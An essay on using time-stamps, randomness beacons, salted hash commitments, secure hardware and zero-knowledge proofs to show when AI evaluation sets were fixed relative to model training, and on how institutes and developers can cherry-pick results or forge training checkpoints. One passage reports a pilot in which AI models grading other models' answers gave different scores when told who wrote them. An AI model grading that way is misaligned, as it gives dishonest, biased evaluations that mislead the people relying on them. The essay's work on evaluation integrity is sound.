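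That list omits hash functions, but this is weak evidence that they are safe, because the list gives only examples and the NSA was asking about keys, signatures and certificates. A better reason for confidence is that SHA-256 lacks the algebraic structure that RSA and elliptic curves rely on, so a flaw in that mathematics would not carry over to it. No attack on the full function is publicly known, and nothing public suggests that the secret findings concern it.

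A signed stamp fails if either the hash function or the signature scheme is broken. If a service signs its RFC 3161 certificates with P-256, anyone who can compute the secret key from the public one can back-date files as easily as if they had stolen the key. A stamp that consists only of hashes leading to a root published in a newspaper has no signature to forge.

OpenTimestamps is nearly as well protected. Bitcoin's users authorise payments with signatures on a 256-bit elliptic curve, so breaking those signatures might let thieves spend other people's coins. But the order of the old blocks depends on SHA-256 and on the work that went into mining them. Future stamps are in greater danger, because a collapse in the currency's value could drive miners away and make new blocks easier to rewrite.

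An institute that has only a signed stamp from March can still renew it by hashing the file and the certificate together and putting the result in the Bitcoin ledger. Bayer and colleagues applied the same reasoning to signatures, which remain good evidence if someone stamped them, along with the signed document, before anyone could forge them. Nobody outside a small group knows when elliptic-curve signatures could first be forged. Anthropic and OpenAI write that the weaknesses have always existed, and Soghoian asks whether the NSA found them first. A testing institute probably had no access to such secrets, so a prompt renewal should satisfy most developers, but with a root printed in March they would not have had to consider whether the institute could forge the stamp.

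## Why a time-stamp bounds a date on one side only

If nobody has broken the hash function and the published root is genuine, the testing institute's stamp proves that its 500 questions existed by March 12, 2026. The stamp would be equally valid whether an employee finished them that morning or wrote them in 2016.

A time-stamp gives the latest possible date for the institute's questions (an upper bound) but not the earliest (a lower bound). It can therefore show that the questions existed before a model's training, but not that the institute wrote them after the developer had fixed the model.

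### Causing an event and reporting one

Bayer and colleagues began their 1992 paper with two kinds of evidence about a document's date. To prove that a document existed by a given time, its owner has to use it to cause an event that other people can observe. She can prove that it did not exist before a given time only by including something in it that nobody could have predicted until then.

If a newspaper prints a root hash that covers a set of questions, the questions must be older than the newspaper, because nobody can compute a file's hash before the file exists. A photograph of a hostage holding that day's paper sets a limit in the other direction. It can't have been taken a week earlier, because nobody knew the front page then, unless somebody has pasted a new front page into an old picture.

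Hashes are useful for both purposes. The owner can publish the hash of her file, and she can report a whole newspaper by putting its 32-byte hash in the file. If the file contains a value that became public at time T₀, and an anchor with the file's hash appeared at time T₁, then

T₀ < t ≤ T₁,

where t is the time at which she finished the file.

Linking also puts a lower bound on the date of the institute's certificate 103, because the certificate contains the photographer's hash and so must have been issued after his request. The questions don't contain that hash, so they could have been written before his request.

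### Stamping as part of creation

Haber and Stornetta pointed out this limit in 1991. Their schemes bound the time of stamping on both sides. But if any time can pass between a document's creation and its stamping, no method can prove more than that the document existed when it was stamped. They concluded that, in general, a time-stamp is evidence only that nobody has back-dated the document.

Haber and Stornetta allowed one exception, for cases in which stamping is part of the act of creation. Their example is a telephone switch. Before connecting a call, the switch could require linking information from the previous call, and at the end it would pass new linking information to the next one. Each call would then have a fixed place between its neighbours. They thought the same method could work for stock trades and currency exchanges.

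Linked time-stamping suits stock trades particularly well, because a trade doesn't exist until the exchange carries it out, so nobody can complete one early and submit it later. A telephone call also happens only when the switch connects it, but the callers may be reading from an old script, and the links would show when the call took place, not when the script was written.

Test questions are more like the script, because people write them without using a time-stamping service. The institute could still build stamping into the test, with software that sends the model each question only after linking the previous answer into a chain. That would help to date the test session, but the questions could have been written at any time before it.

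### Randomness beacons

The harder an event is to predict, the stronger the lower bound it puts on a file's date. If the institute put the winner of a two-candidate election in its file, it could have prepared two files beforehand and thrown away the one with the wrong winner. For a football score, it might need a few dozen files.

A randomness beacon is a public source that regularly issues signed, dated random values. *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019) describes the format NIST uses. Each value, called a pulse, has 512 fresh random bits, so a forger would have to prepare 2⁵¹² files in advance to be sure of having the right one. The NIST beacon, which still carries a "beta" label, issues a pulse every 60 seconds and links the pulses in a hash chain.

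The project began in 2011, after the cryptographer Ron Rivest suggested to NIST that public randomness could help people audit voting machines. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* lists other uses, such as choosing the control group in a clinical trial or assigning court cases to judges. In each case, people who weren't present can later check that nobody picked the outcome.

Old pulses remain public, so anyone can copy one into a new file. A pulse from March proves that the file containing it is no older than March, but someone may have created the file in December. A client who wants to narrow the range of possible dates can include the latest pulse and have the file stamped immediately.

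The pulses need a lower bound too. A dishonest operator could calculate next year's pulses today and give them to a friend, who could then write a file that seems to date from next year. To limit this, Kelsey and colleagues provide for the operator to insert unpredictable outside values at scheduled times. Nobody can calculate the pulses that follow an insertion until the outside value is known. But the operator could still calculate the pulses between insertions in advance.

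Users can also combine several beacons. Each pulse contains a commitment to a random value that the beacon will reveal in the next pulse, so no operator can choose that value after seeing the other beacons' values. The combination is unpredictable if at least one operator is honest.

Another beacon, drand, divides the work among several independent operators and issues a value every three seconds. No group of operators smaller than a set threshold can predict a value. *High-Frequency Financial Data for Public Randomness* (2026) identifies a weakness in beacons that rely on contributions from their participants. A participant that uses a poor random number generator or shares its starting value with others looks the same in the records as an honest one. For most beacons now in use, the claim that nobody knew a value in advance is therefore partly an assumption. The paper proposes instead a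 public calculation on public data, which anyone can repeat.

### Old questions and new pulses

Suppose the institute adds today's pulse to the bottom of its ten-year-old questions and has the file stamped. Nobody could have produced this exact file yesterday. But the pulse dates only the combination, just as a front page pasted into an old photograph dates only the edited photograph. The pulse sets a lower bound on the date of a part of the file only if a different pulse would have changed that part.

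Recording the pulse's number is not enough either. Beacons publish on a fixed schedule, so anyone can work out today which number will be current at noon next Friday. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) make this point in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* about their own protocol, in which a dataset's owner signs only the number of a drand round. They suggest that signing the random value as well would prove that the signature was made after the value was published.

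The institute could give a question's date a lower bound by letting the pulse determine some of the question's content. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), which tests AI agents on problems in electric power engineering, has a suitable design, though it doesn't use a beacon. For the held-out version, a program redraws the numbers in the public problems, such as the properties of the network, the weather and the location of a fault. The numbers depend on a random seed that the operator keeps secret. Since the operator could have chosen the seed at any time, it doesn't date the numbers.

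The operator could fix this by committing to the private seed, waiting for a pulse, and hashing the two together to get the program's seed. The new numbers would be younger than the pulse and still secret. Without the commitment, the operator could try many private seeds after seeing the pulse, and one of them might reproduce an old set of numbers if a problem has only a few possible sets. Either way, the structure of the problems would be as old as the public originals.

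#### Choosing from an older pool

NoCherry, a protocol by Karamuk and colleagues, uses a beacon to choose among items that already exist. It is meant for owners of private benchmarks who want to show outsiders a fair sample of their questions. An owner who picks the sample herself can leave out the bad questions.

She first hashes each item together with a salt, a long random string that keeps people from guessing the item from its hash. She signs the list of hashes and sends it to several independent servers. Three to six seconds after she signs, drand issues the value that determines which items she must reveal. A server that receives the list too late has to reject it, since she might have seen the value and changed the list.

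If at least one of the required servers is honest and drand is secure, the list was made before the random value was generated, and the selection was made afterward. This establishes the latest date the questions could have been written but not the earliest, so a sample drawn this morning may consist entirely of questions from 2016.

Even a fair sample can miss bad items. If the owner must reveal about 10% of the items, the chance that at least one bad item turns up is above 99% when there are 50, but only 10% when there is one. The owner could also register five slightly different lists and show only the most favorable sample. With ten bad items among 1,000, this would raise her chance of hiding them all from 35% to 88%. To prevent this, the servers accept only one list under each name, and the parties agree on the name in advance. The protocol does not show that the list contains every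 question in the benchmark.

*BulkPR-Bench* (Xiong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a beacon in a similar way. It contains 581 proposed changes to the code of 18 software projects, and an AI agent has to decide which changes to accept and in what order. The beacon determines the changes' neutral labels and arrival order, which should prevent the benchmark's makers from choosing an order that suits a particular model.

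The labels and the arrival order therefore can't be older than the pulse. The beacon doesn't set an earliest date for the code, which Xiong and colleagues describe as newly written. They don't name the beacon or the pulse in the paper, so a reader would need further records to repeat the draw.

### Circuits that may be older than their dates

Some benchmarks use the dates of public material to find questions that a model could not have seen in training. In *SGAnalog*, Li and Ding (2026) collected circuit designs from Tiny Tapeout, a project through which people have small chips made in shared production runs. In one of their two tests, a model is given a circuit diagram and lists which components are connected. For each of the 66 diagrams, Li and Ding compared the date of the submitted version in git with the model's training cutoff.

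Claude Fable 5 has a cutoff of January 2026, and 13 diagrams have a later date. The model got four of these right (30.8%) and 33 of the 53 earlier ones (62.3%). The newer diagrams may simply be harder, so Li and Ding don't conclude that the model had memorised the older circuits. Two models with earlier cutoffs, which allow a more even split, did not do consistently better on older circuits. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 38.9% on the newer diagrams and 40.0% on the older ones, while GPT-5 did slightly better on the newer ones.

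A version from March 2026 cannot have been in data collected by January, but Li and Ding note that this rules out only that exact version. An earlier version of the same design may have been public for years.

Designers also resubmit old circuits and copy one another's projects. Among the 357 complete designs that Li and Ding could compare automatically, 84 were redundant. They found 43 groups of likely duplicates, 32 of which spanned more than one project. So a late date on one copy doesn't even show that the circuit was new to the internet.

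Even if the designer's clock was right, the git date, like a time-stamp, shows only that the design existed by that date. It records when she saved this version, and she may have drawn the circuit long before. If she had stamped each version with Haber and Stornetta's scheme, she would have had better evidence that the design existed by March, but no evidence that it didn't exist in January.

### A plan before the pulse and an experiment after it

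The August 2026 study SPECFORM combined a time-stamp with a beacon. In *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM…*, Panossian (2026) had two AI models turn descriptions of psychological theories into programs, to find out whether the models' programs would be more alike if the descriptions were written as labelled instructions instead of ordinary prose.

The experiment had 16 blocks with two slots each. In every block, the equivalent of a coin toss decided which slot got the instructions and which got the prose. With two models and five theories, this made 320 requests. If Panossian had known the results of the tosses while setting the criteria for success, he could have adjusted the criteria to suit them. He therefore needed to show that the plan came before the tosses.

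He completed the text of the plan on August 4 and had it stamped in two ways, with a signed RFC 3161 certificate and through three OpenTimestamps servers. On August 7, at 17:33 UTC, he sealed and stamped the complete setup, including the software, the tests and the rules for handling failures. The seal named a single future pulse of the NIST beacon, number 1894079. NIST published that pulse at 19:28, an hour and 54 minutes after the seal. Panossian's software then calculated

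assignment = SHA-256(fixed label, hash of the seal, value of the pulse).

The first 16 bits of the result were the coin tosses. The other 240 determined details such as the labels on the requests and the order in which the software ran them. The models had answered all 320 requests by 19:54. The rules did not allow a second draw or a substitute pulse.

A reader can check the order without Panossian's help:

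1. Hash the sealed file and compare the result with the published hash.
2. Check the RFC 3161 certificate, which works offline, and read the time in it.
3. Check the OpenTimestamps proofs against the Bitcoin ledger.
4. Get pulse 1894079 from NIST, and check its signature and its link to the pulse before it.
5. Confirm that the time in the certificate is earlier than the time of the pulse.
6. Repeat the calculation above and compare the result with the published assignment.

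When Panossian counted the OpenTimestamps proofs for all the study's files, 71 of 76 led to a Bitcoin block. The other five had been made that same day and were still waiting for one. Bitcoin's block times are too imprecise to prove a gap of less than two hours, so proving the order of the final seal and the pulse depends mainly on trusting the company that signed the RFC 3161 certificate. The evidence for the plan's text is stronger, because the text is three days older than the pulse, and block times can easily establish a gap of that size.

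The order matters because the coin tosses are calculated partly from the seal's hash. Somebody who wrote the seal after the pulse could change a space in it and get new tosses. Getting a particular set of 16 tosses would take about 65,536 tries on average, which a laptop can do in well under a second.

The pulse sets a lower bound on the date of the coin tosses and of everything calculated from them, including the final requests, which contain labels derived from the pulse. The theories, the wording of the descriptions and the criteria have no lower bound and could be years old. That doesn't weaken the study, because Panossian needed to show only that they came before the draw.

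He couldn't show that he had never tried the experiment before. He concedes that a dishonest researcher could have sent the models other requests without disclosing them, and no stamp on the plan would reveal those requests.

There were three earlier attempts, and he disclosed all of them. The first failed because a file was missing. The second failed when the computer went into standby 29 minutes before the pulse. In the third, the software drew the coin tosses and sent all 320 requests before a check showed that the next command couldn't run.

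Panossian reports that he abandoned each attempt before calculating any results, and he stamped a record of each failure before starting again. The stamps show that he didn't write these records after the final experiment, but not that nobody looked at the 320 answers from the third attempt. He acknowledges that what he learned from the failures could have influenced the final design. Any such influence didn't help his hypothesis, which failed 89 of the 108 checks he set for it.

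## What a stamped hash does not say about the file

Panossian told his readers about three failed attempts, but his stamps would have been just as valid if he had not mentioned them. A stamp ties one file to one time. It doesn't show what other files its owner made or whether the stamped file is any good, so a testing institute can mislead people with a genuine stamp.

### Hidden drafts

Suppose the institute writes 20 sets of 100 safety questions in March, all equally fair, and stamps each set separately. In December it runs a new model on all of them. The model's true accuracy is 50%, meaning that it would answer half of all such questions correctly. Its score on any one set varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

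√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05,

or five percentage points. The best of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the institute can expect a best score of

50% + 1.87 × 5% ≈ 59%.

It publishes that set with its March stamp and does not publish the other 19. On a single set, this model would reach 59% only about once in 23 tries. With 20 sets to choose from, it reaches 59% on at least one about 60% of the time. If it wanted the model to look bad, it could publish the set with the worst score instead, probably about 41%.

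This works less well with longer sets. With 500 questions in each set, the expected best score falls to about 54%. But a program that generates questions can make 1,000 sets as easily as 20, and the best of 1,000 short sets would score about 66%.

*MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) uses such a program to test models on medical physics, including radiation dose calculations. The program generates 1,200 secret test items from a random 32-byte key, and Nusrat published a hash so that any later change to the items could be detected. Someone could try many keys and publish the hash for the one that gave the scores they wanted. Nothing suggests that Nusrat did this, and the gain would have been small. With 600 calculation items, a model that scores 94% would gain about two points from the best of 20 keys.

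Developers can do the same with models. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites a study which found that companies tested up to 27 private variants of a model on the public ranking Chatbot Arena and disclosed only the best. Cruz and Aji propose an exam for which each developer submits one frozen model before anyone outside a small committee sees the tasks.

The equivalent for test sets is to register their number in advance. In March the institute announces that it has 20 sets and will report the results of all of them. The average of the 20 scores has a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so chance can no longer raise the reported score much.

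The entry counts that Buldas and Laur build into their hash trees can back up the announcement. If the institute publishes its root with the number 20, a reader who receives one set in December knows to ask for the other 19. But the number covers only that tree. The institute could have published another root elsewhere, so it also has to say in advance where its roots will appear.

Haber and Stornetta suggested a simpler method in 1991. A company hashes every document it creates during the day, adds the hashes to a daily log, and has only the log stamped in the evening. This requires one stamp a day instead of one per document. It also reveals missing documents, because the log contains a hash for which nobody can produce a file. They had in mind companies that find out which of their papers are incriminating only much later, when they can no longer alter them undetected.

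The institute is in a similar position, since it learns only in December which set makes the model look good. The log helps only if the staff enter every draft, because a draft they never entered leaves no gap. The institute could make omissions harder by having its testing software write the log and run only the sets that are in it.

### Contents that outsiders can guess

A hash hides a file only if nobody can guess the contents. Suppose the institute publishes the hash of an answer key for ten questions with four options each. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible keys, and a laptop can hash all of them in about a second. If the institute hashes each question separately with its correct answer, anyone who knows the question needs at most four tries to find the answer.

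The remedy is to add a salt before hashing, as owners do in the NoCherry protocol. *IMMACULATE* (2026), which proposes a way to audit companies that run language models, gives the usual form:

c = H(m ‖ r),

where m is the content, r is the salt and ‖ means that one follows the other. If r has 32 random bytes, somebody who has narrowed m down to four options still has to guess which of 2²⁵⁶ salts goes with it. To open the commitment, the institute shows both m and r.

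Each item needs its own salt, because opening one item reveals its salt, and a shared salt would then no longer protect the other items. The salt should have a fixed length. Otherwise the institute could move the boundary between answer and salt, since the answer "12" followed by a salt beginning with "5" is the same string as the answer "125" followed by the rest of that salt. The institute has to store the salts as carefully as the questions, because if it loses one, it can no longer prove that the item matches the stamp.

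Scores are guessable too. In *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) had AI models grade other models' answers, both with and without knowing who had written them. In this small pilot, some graders changed their scores when they knew. One gave a model's answers about the politics of computer chips seven more points on average when it knew which model had written them. Pardasani and Singh propose that a grader publish a hash of its score and a secret salt before it learns whose answer it has graded. Without the salt, anyone could find the score by hashing every possible score and comparing the results.

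Hash trees have the same weakness, because the proof for question 417 includes the hash of its neighbour, question 418. Buldas and Laur stress that a hash tree fixes its entries but doesn't hide them, however good the hash function is. If the questions are public and only the answers are secret, an outsider can find the answer to question 418 within four tries.

He can then continue up the proof. The next hash combines questions 419 and 420, which have 16 possible pairs of answers, and the one after that combines four questions, which have 256 possibilities. The fifth combines 16 questions and has about 4.3 billion possibilities, which a good graphics card can try in less than a minute. So by opening question 417, the institute could reveal the answers to questions 418 through 448. If it builds the tree from salted hashes, opening question 417 reveals only that question's salt, and the other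 answers stay secret.

### Changes that a hash misses or exaggerates

A hash depends on the exact bits of a file, so it can change even when the test stays the same. This happens if an employee opens the question file in another program and saves it with different line endings. An honest institute that kept only the new copy would have no file matching the stamped hash, so it could not use the stamp to show that the test existed by the stamped date.

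The opposite mistake, assuming that an unchanged hash means an unchanged test, is more dangerous. If the file contains a link to an image, somebody can replace the image without affecting the hash. Many tests also use one AI model to grade another model's answers. If the developer updates the grading model, the scores can change while the stamped file stays the same.

Such details can change which system ranks higher. In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) used two answer keys to score the same stored answers from two systems that look for relations in documents, such as who was born where. They measured how much worse each system did when a relation was spread over several sentences. This gap was 3.1 points larger for the first system than for the second with the original key, but 0.5 points smaller, practically a tie, with an officially corrected key.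 Ten of the 13 reversals in their audit came from a different setting, the threshold at which a system counts a relation as found.

Cruz and Aji describe a similar case with GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Two models made the same number of errors on the original version, but on a version with corrected answers, one made eight times as many as the other.

Scoring software can matter even more. Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026), in *CAUSALVERIFY*, tested whether models can write programs that estimate causal effects correctly. They report changing their scoring method three times after collecting most of the programs. Among the programs that ran without an error, the share they counted as wrong fell from 56.1% to 15.5%, though the ranking of the models stayed the same. A stamp on the questions alone would have stayed valid through all three changes.

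The institute should therefore stamp everything that can affect the score. *Know2Guess* (2026), a test of whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge, is a good example. Before scoring, the project hashed the test files, the model and prompt settings, the software that ran and graded the test, and the code that combined the results. A complete bundle would contain:

- the questions in their final order, with each image or document included instead of linked
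- the answer key and any alternative answers that count as correct
- the scoring program, with its thresholds and the part that finds the answer in the model's output
- the exact prompts, their language, the required output format and the model settings
- the rules for time-outs, retries, repeated runs and averaging
- the grading model, if there is one, and its instructions
- the versions of all other software.

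A grading model is the hardest item to include. The institute can hash the model's weights if they are public, but if the model is available only through a company's website or interface, the institute can record a name and version but has to trust the company not to change the model under that label. The institute can at least store each grade for others to check later. Nusrat avoids the problem by grading with an ordinary program that converts units and checks whether a number is close enough to the correct one.

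Cruz and Aji suggest that organisers publish the hash of an encrypted archive containing the tasks and scoring code. But with some common encryption methods, a cheat can construct one encrypted file that decrypts to different contents under two keys. Hashing the unencrypted archive with a salt is safer.

### Corrections as new versions

Somebody will eventually find a mistake in the bundle. After testing 12 models, Nusrat read an American report on radiation shielding and found that the hardest shielding questions contradicted it or left something unspecified on two points. Twelve answers that the grader had marked wrong agreed with the report.

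Nusrat left version 1.0 and its scores unchanged, regraded the stored answers to measure the effect, and announced the corrections for version 1.1. Accepting the 12 answers would have raised the scores of six models. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, would have gone from 99.5% to 100%. But the statistical tests would still have separated the same pairs of models.

An institute that quietly replaced the faulty questions would no longer have a file that matched its stamp. It can make the correction openly instead:

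1. Keep the old bundle and its stamp, and label all existing scores with the old version number.
2. List each change with the reason for it, and state whether anyone had seen the models' answers before deciding on it.
3. Put this list and the old bundle's hash into the new bundle, and stamp it.
4. Regrade the stored answers and publish both scores. If the wording of a question has changed, run all the models again.

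Zhang and colleagues keep a dated record of this kind, from version 1.0 to version 1.6. In it they explain what prompted each change they made after seeing evidence, and acknowledge that they made two of the changes with some knowledge of the results. When they found a mistake in a published column, they printed the correction beside the original. Cruz and Aji would set rules before the exam that require organisers who find a scoring error to disclose it, repair it and rerun every model.

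If the institute corrects 20 of its 500 questions in December, the March stamp doesn't cover the corrected bundle, which needs a new stamp with a later date. But if the March stamp covered a hash tree of the questions, the institute can still prove that the other 480 existed in March, so only the corrected ones lose the earlier date.

### Authorship and quality

Anyone can stamp a copy of a file, as Project Timestamper did with web pages that other people had written. Haber and Stornetta's certificates contain a client number, but this only identifies the client who sent the hash.

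Even the earliest stamp doesn't prove authorship. A contractor who proofreads the institute's questions could stamp them a day before the institute does. The institute can protect itself by stamping its drafts as it writes them, before anybody else sees them. Its stamps on the drafts would then be older than the contractor's stamp on the finished questions.

A stamp is also equally valid for a good test and a bad one. Nusrat cites an audit of MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, that flagged 27.3% of its items as probably having the wrong answer. Mistakes can survive careful checking, as they did in Nusrat's own work. A second program, written without looking at the first one's solutions, agreed with it almost perfectly on 60,000 items, but both programs followed the same specification, and the problem with the shielding questions was in that specification.

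So an expert has to look at the questions. For a secret set, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, suggest opening a random sample much as NoCherry does, except that an auditor picks the items instead of a beacon. If only 95% of the items are good, the chance that 100 randomly chosen items all pass is about

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006.

The institute would have to show the auditor 100 of its 500 questions for this, and he can only object to mistakes he recognises.

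### Whether the institute ran the stamped set

Rajore and colleagues acknowledge that an owner who passes the audit can still cheat. She can show the auditor a good set and then test the model on a poor one, so the stamp and the audit are both genuine but the score comes from a different file.

The software in *Know2Guess* accepted a model's answers only if the hash of the questions matched the one recorded beforehand. This simple check catches accidents, but it wouldn't stop an institute that controls the software and wants to deceive people. If the institute later publishes the questions and the model's answers, anyone can hash the questions, regrade the answers, and rerun the model if it is still available, but the questions will no longer be secret.

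Rajore and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft Research India, wanted a check that keeps the questions secret. In their proposal the owner gives the same commitment c to the auditor and to the model's developer. When she reports a score v, she also has to prove that

H(questions ‖ r) = c and score(model, questions) = v.

She can do this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a calculation is correct without revealing the data it used. If she had tested the model on other questions, she couldn't produce a valid proof.

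The alternative is secure hardware, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the operator cannot read or alter. The owner sends it the questions and the salt. Software running there hashes them, compares the result with c and runs the test only if the two match. This requires no zero-knowledge proof, but everyone has to trust the hardware.

In 2024 Rajore and colleagues measured the time and data transfer needed to test a model without the model's owner and the test set's owner seeing each other's data. With the language model Llama 2 7B, an ordinary graphics processor took 0.0530 seconds per question, and one in secure mode took 0.0535. A purely cryptographic method, in which the owners' computers exchanged encrypted data, took 12.3 seconds per question and sent about 199 terabytes back and forth for 5,153 questions. These figures do not include a zero-knowledge proof that the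 test set's owner used the right set. The most efficient cryptographic systems assume that both sides follow the instructions, so they could not replace that proof.

#### Signed results from secure hardware

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses the hardware approach to produce a public record. The auditor loads the encrypted questions and scoring code, and the developer loads the encrypted model. After the test, the hardware signs an attestation, a statement containing the score and the hashes of the model, the code and the questions. The attestation then goes into a transparency log, where a reader can compare the hash of the questions with the one the institute stamped in March. The two will match only if the software hashes the same bundle with the same salt.

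Their scheme also lets the hardware sign the replies that users get from the developer's service after the test, which shows that the replies came from the model that was tested.

The prototype was slow and expensive because it ran on ordinary processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text), compared with $0.12 on a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues also had to compress the model. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full version, so a careful reader would check which version a signed score belongs to.

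Newer hardware has removed much of this overhead. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues noted that secure mode didn't work across several graphics processors, which ruled out the largest models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that also encrypts the connections between the processors. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, reports that secure mode adds less than 7% overhead when running a model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion.

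Readers still have to trust the manufacturer, because every attestation depends on its key, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on machines from several manufacturers, so that each reader can choose which manufacturer to trust. That makes a false score harder to pass off, but a flaw in any of the machines could then leak the questions.

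#### Proofs without trusted hardware

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this dependence, and they are getting faster. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to the model's weights. The auditor chooses the test texts only after that, so the developer can't adjust the model to them. The developer then runs the model and proves that the committed weights produce the stated score.

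Proving the main operations of a model on a 512-token text took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second. These times don't cover every step of a complete test, and the largest models are far bigger than these.

The scheme hides the model but not the questions, which are part of the public statement. Anyone can therefore hash the questions and compare the result with the hash stamped in March. But because this reveals the questions, the institute can use its secret set in this way only once. Hiding both the questions and the model from outsiders would require a larger proof or secure hardware.

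None of these methods limits how many times the institute can run the test. A model often gives different answers to the same question, so the institute could run the stamped set 20 times on secure hardware and publish only the best attestation. To prevent this, the hardware would have to record each run in the public log before the institute sees the score.

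## Whether a stamp can show that an evaluation set predates a training run

Suppose the testing institute has avoided all these problems. It stamped the complete bundle in March, ran the model on it once and published the score. It would now like to add that its questions are older than the model's training, so that nobody can have written them around this particular model. The argument needs three premises:

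1. The evaluation set existed by a certain time, T.
2. The training run began after T.
3. The tested model came from that run and from no earlier one.

The institute's stamp supports only the first premise. The other two concern events in the developer's data centre, which the institute probably did not observe.

### Two stamps and three histories

Say the institute stamped its set on March 1, 2026, and the developer stamped a hash of the model's weights on July 1. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine the model's answers. The set looks four months older than the model, but the two stamps fit at least three histories:

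| Training | Is the set older than the start of training? | Is it older than the finished model? |
|---|---|---|
| April to June | Yes | Yes |
| January to June | No | Yes |
| November to January | No | No |

In the last case, the developer finished training in January and didn't stamp the weights until July. The institute could have spent February looking for the model's weak points and writing questions about them.

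To show that the evaluation set predates the training run, the institute needs an earliest possible date for the start of the run. A stamp on the weights, like a release date, shows only that training had ended by then. A stamp on the training log doesn't provide an earliest date either. If the developer stamps a log of the first training step on April 10, the log existed by April 10, but the step may have happened in January.

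The January start can matter even though the finished model didn't exist until June, because a half-trained model existed in February. The developer could have tried it on many subjects and suggested to a friendly institute 500 questions on those it handled well. If the institute had no access to unreleased models, readers can ignore this possibility, and the set only needs to be older than the finished model.

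The model's answers can sometimes support that weaker claim. If it can give the scores of 50 football matches played in late May, its training must have continued until then, since nobody could have guessed them all in February. The tester has to make sure that the scores come from the weights, because a model may also get recent facts from a search tool or from its system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider puts before each conversation. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that the system prompt of Anthropic's chat service mentioned the US presidential inauguration of January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

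Knowledge of May's football dates only the end of the training. A run that began in January would have picked up the same scores.

### A start date from a beacon

The simplest evidence for the start date is the developer's own statement. Dated logs add detail, but the developer controls them, so they have the same weakness as a private git history. Bills from a cloud company come from a third party, but they show only that the developer rented chips, not which model it trained on them.

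A randomness beacon could provide better evidence. Training from scratch begins with random weights, which a program generates from a short random value called the seed. If the seed depends on a beacon's pulse from April 2, nobody could have known the starting weights on April 1.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, describe a seed that would need only a small change for this purpose. They calculate it from the hashes of all the training documents, d₁ to dₐ, and a 32-bit number r that the developer chooses. With a pulse p added, the seed and the starting weights would be

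s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r ‖ p)

W₀ = G(s),

where G is a public procedure that stretches the seed into a full set of weights. The seed also determines the order in which the model processes the documents. Each training step then calculates new weights from the previous ones and the next batch of data. All the later weights therefore depend on W₀, and through it on the pulse.

This applies the exception that Haber and Stornetta made for telephone calls, where stamping is part of the act of creation. The developer can extend it through the whole run by using checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers routinely save at intervals during training. At each checkpoint, the developer would hash the weights together with the previous checkpoint's record, have the result stamped, and then use a new pulse to shuffle the data for the next stretch of training.

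The shuffling matters because a developer could write a new pulse into an old checkpoint's record, but changing the order of the data would change the weights. The pulse would give each stretch of training an earliest date, and the stamp on the next checkpoint would give it a latest date. Choi and colleagues already suggest a new seed for each batch when a developer collects data in instalments, so the new pulses could be added to their scheme at the same points.

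### Old weights behind a new seed

However, the developer could generate starting weights from April's pulse, put them in the record and never use them. It could start the real run from weights it had already trained in January.

Old material can also enter through the training data. A developer could start from random weights in April but train the model on thousands of answers its January model wrote, and the new model would reproduce some of the older model's behavior.

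So a pulse in the seed is useful only if somebody can check that the recorded run produced the tested model and can see what the training data contained. Researchers have worked on how to check that a run produced a given model since at least 2021, mostly for reasons unrelated to dates.

#### Proof-of-learning

Proof-of-learning was meant to settle disputes over stolen models by relying on training records, which the owner has and a thief who copies the weights does not. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes the scheme. The owner saves a checkpoint every k steps, along with the settings, a record of which data each step used, and signatures of those data. A verifier loads the checkpoint from step t, repeats the next k steps and compares the resulting weights W′ with the owner's next checkpoint.

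The two never match exactly, because graphics processors introduce small differences each time. The verifier therefore accepts the stretch if

d(Wₜ₊ₖ, W′ₜ₊ₖ) < δ,

where d is the distance between the two sets of weights and δ is the tolerance. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original training, so the verifier checks only the few largest changes in each pass through the data. The inventors expected forgeries to contain conspicuous jumps.

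A forger can exploit both shortcuts. Fang and colleagues, who include all seven inventors of the scheme, showed that a forger who has only the finished weights can make up a series of checkpoints that approaches them in steps so small that any error falls within the tolerance. This involves no training, so it takes almost no computation. Alternatively, the forger can provide a few large, genuine steps for the verifier to check and invent the rest. In the paper's experiments with small image-recognition models, a verifier who checked the five largest changes missed all the invented ones.

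A tolerance that depends on the size of each step stopped every attack known at the time, but Fang and colleagues could not prove that it would stop future attacks. A proof would have to show that someone with the finished weights cannot find a valid path to them with less computation than training takes, and this is an open problem in learning theory.

They did give evidence that such a path is hard to find. When they trained the same small model repeatedly on the same data and varied only the randomness, the final weights were on average 71.5 units apart, which is more than the length of the weight vectors (about 55.5). A developer therefore can't expect a new run with April's seed to end at January's weights by chance.

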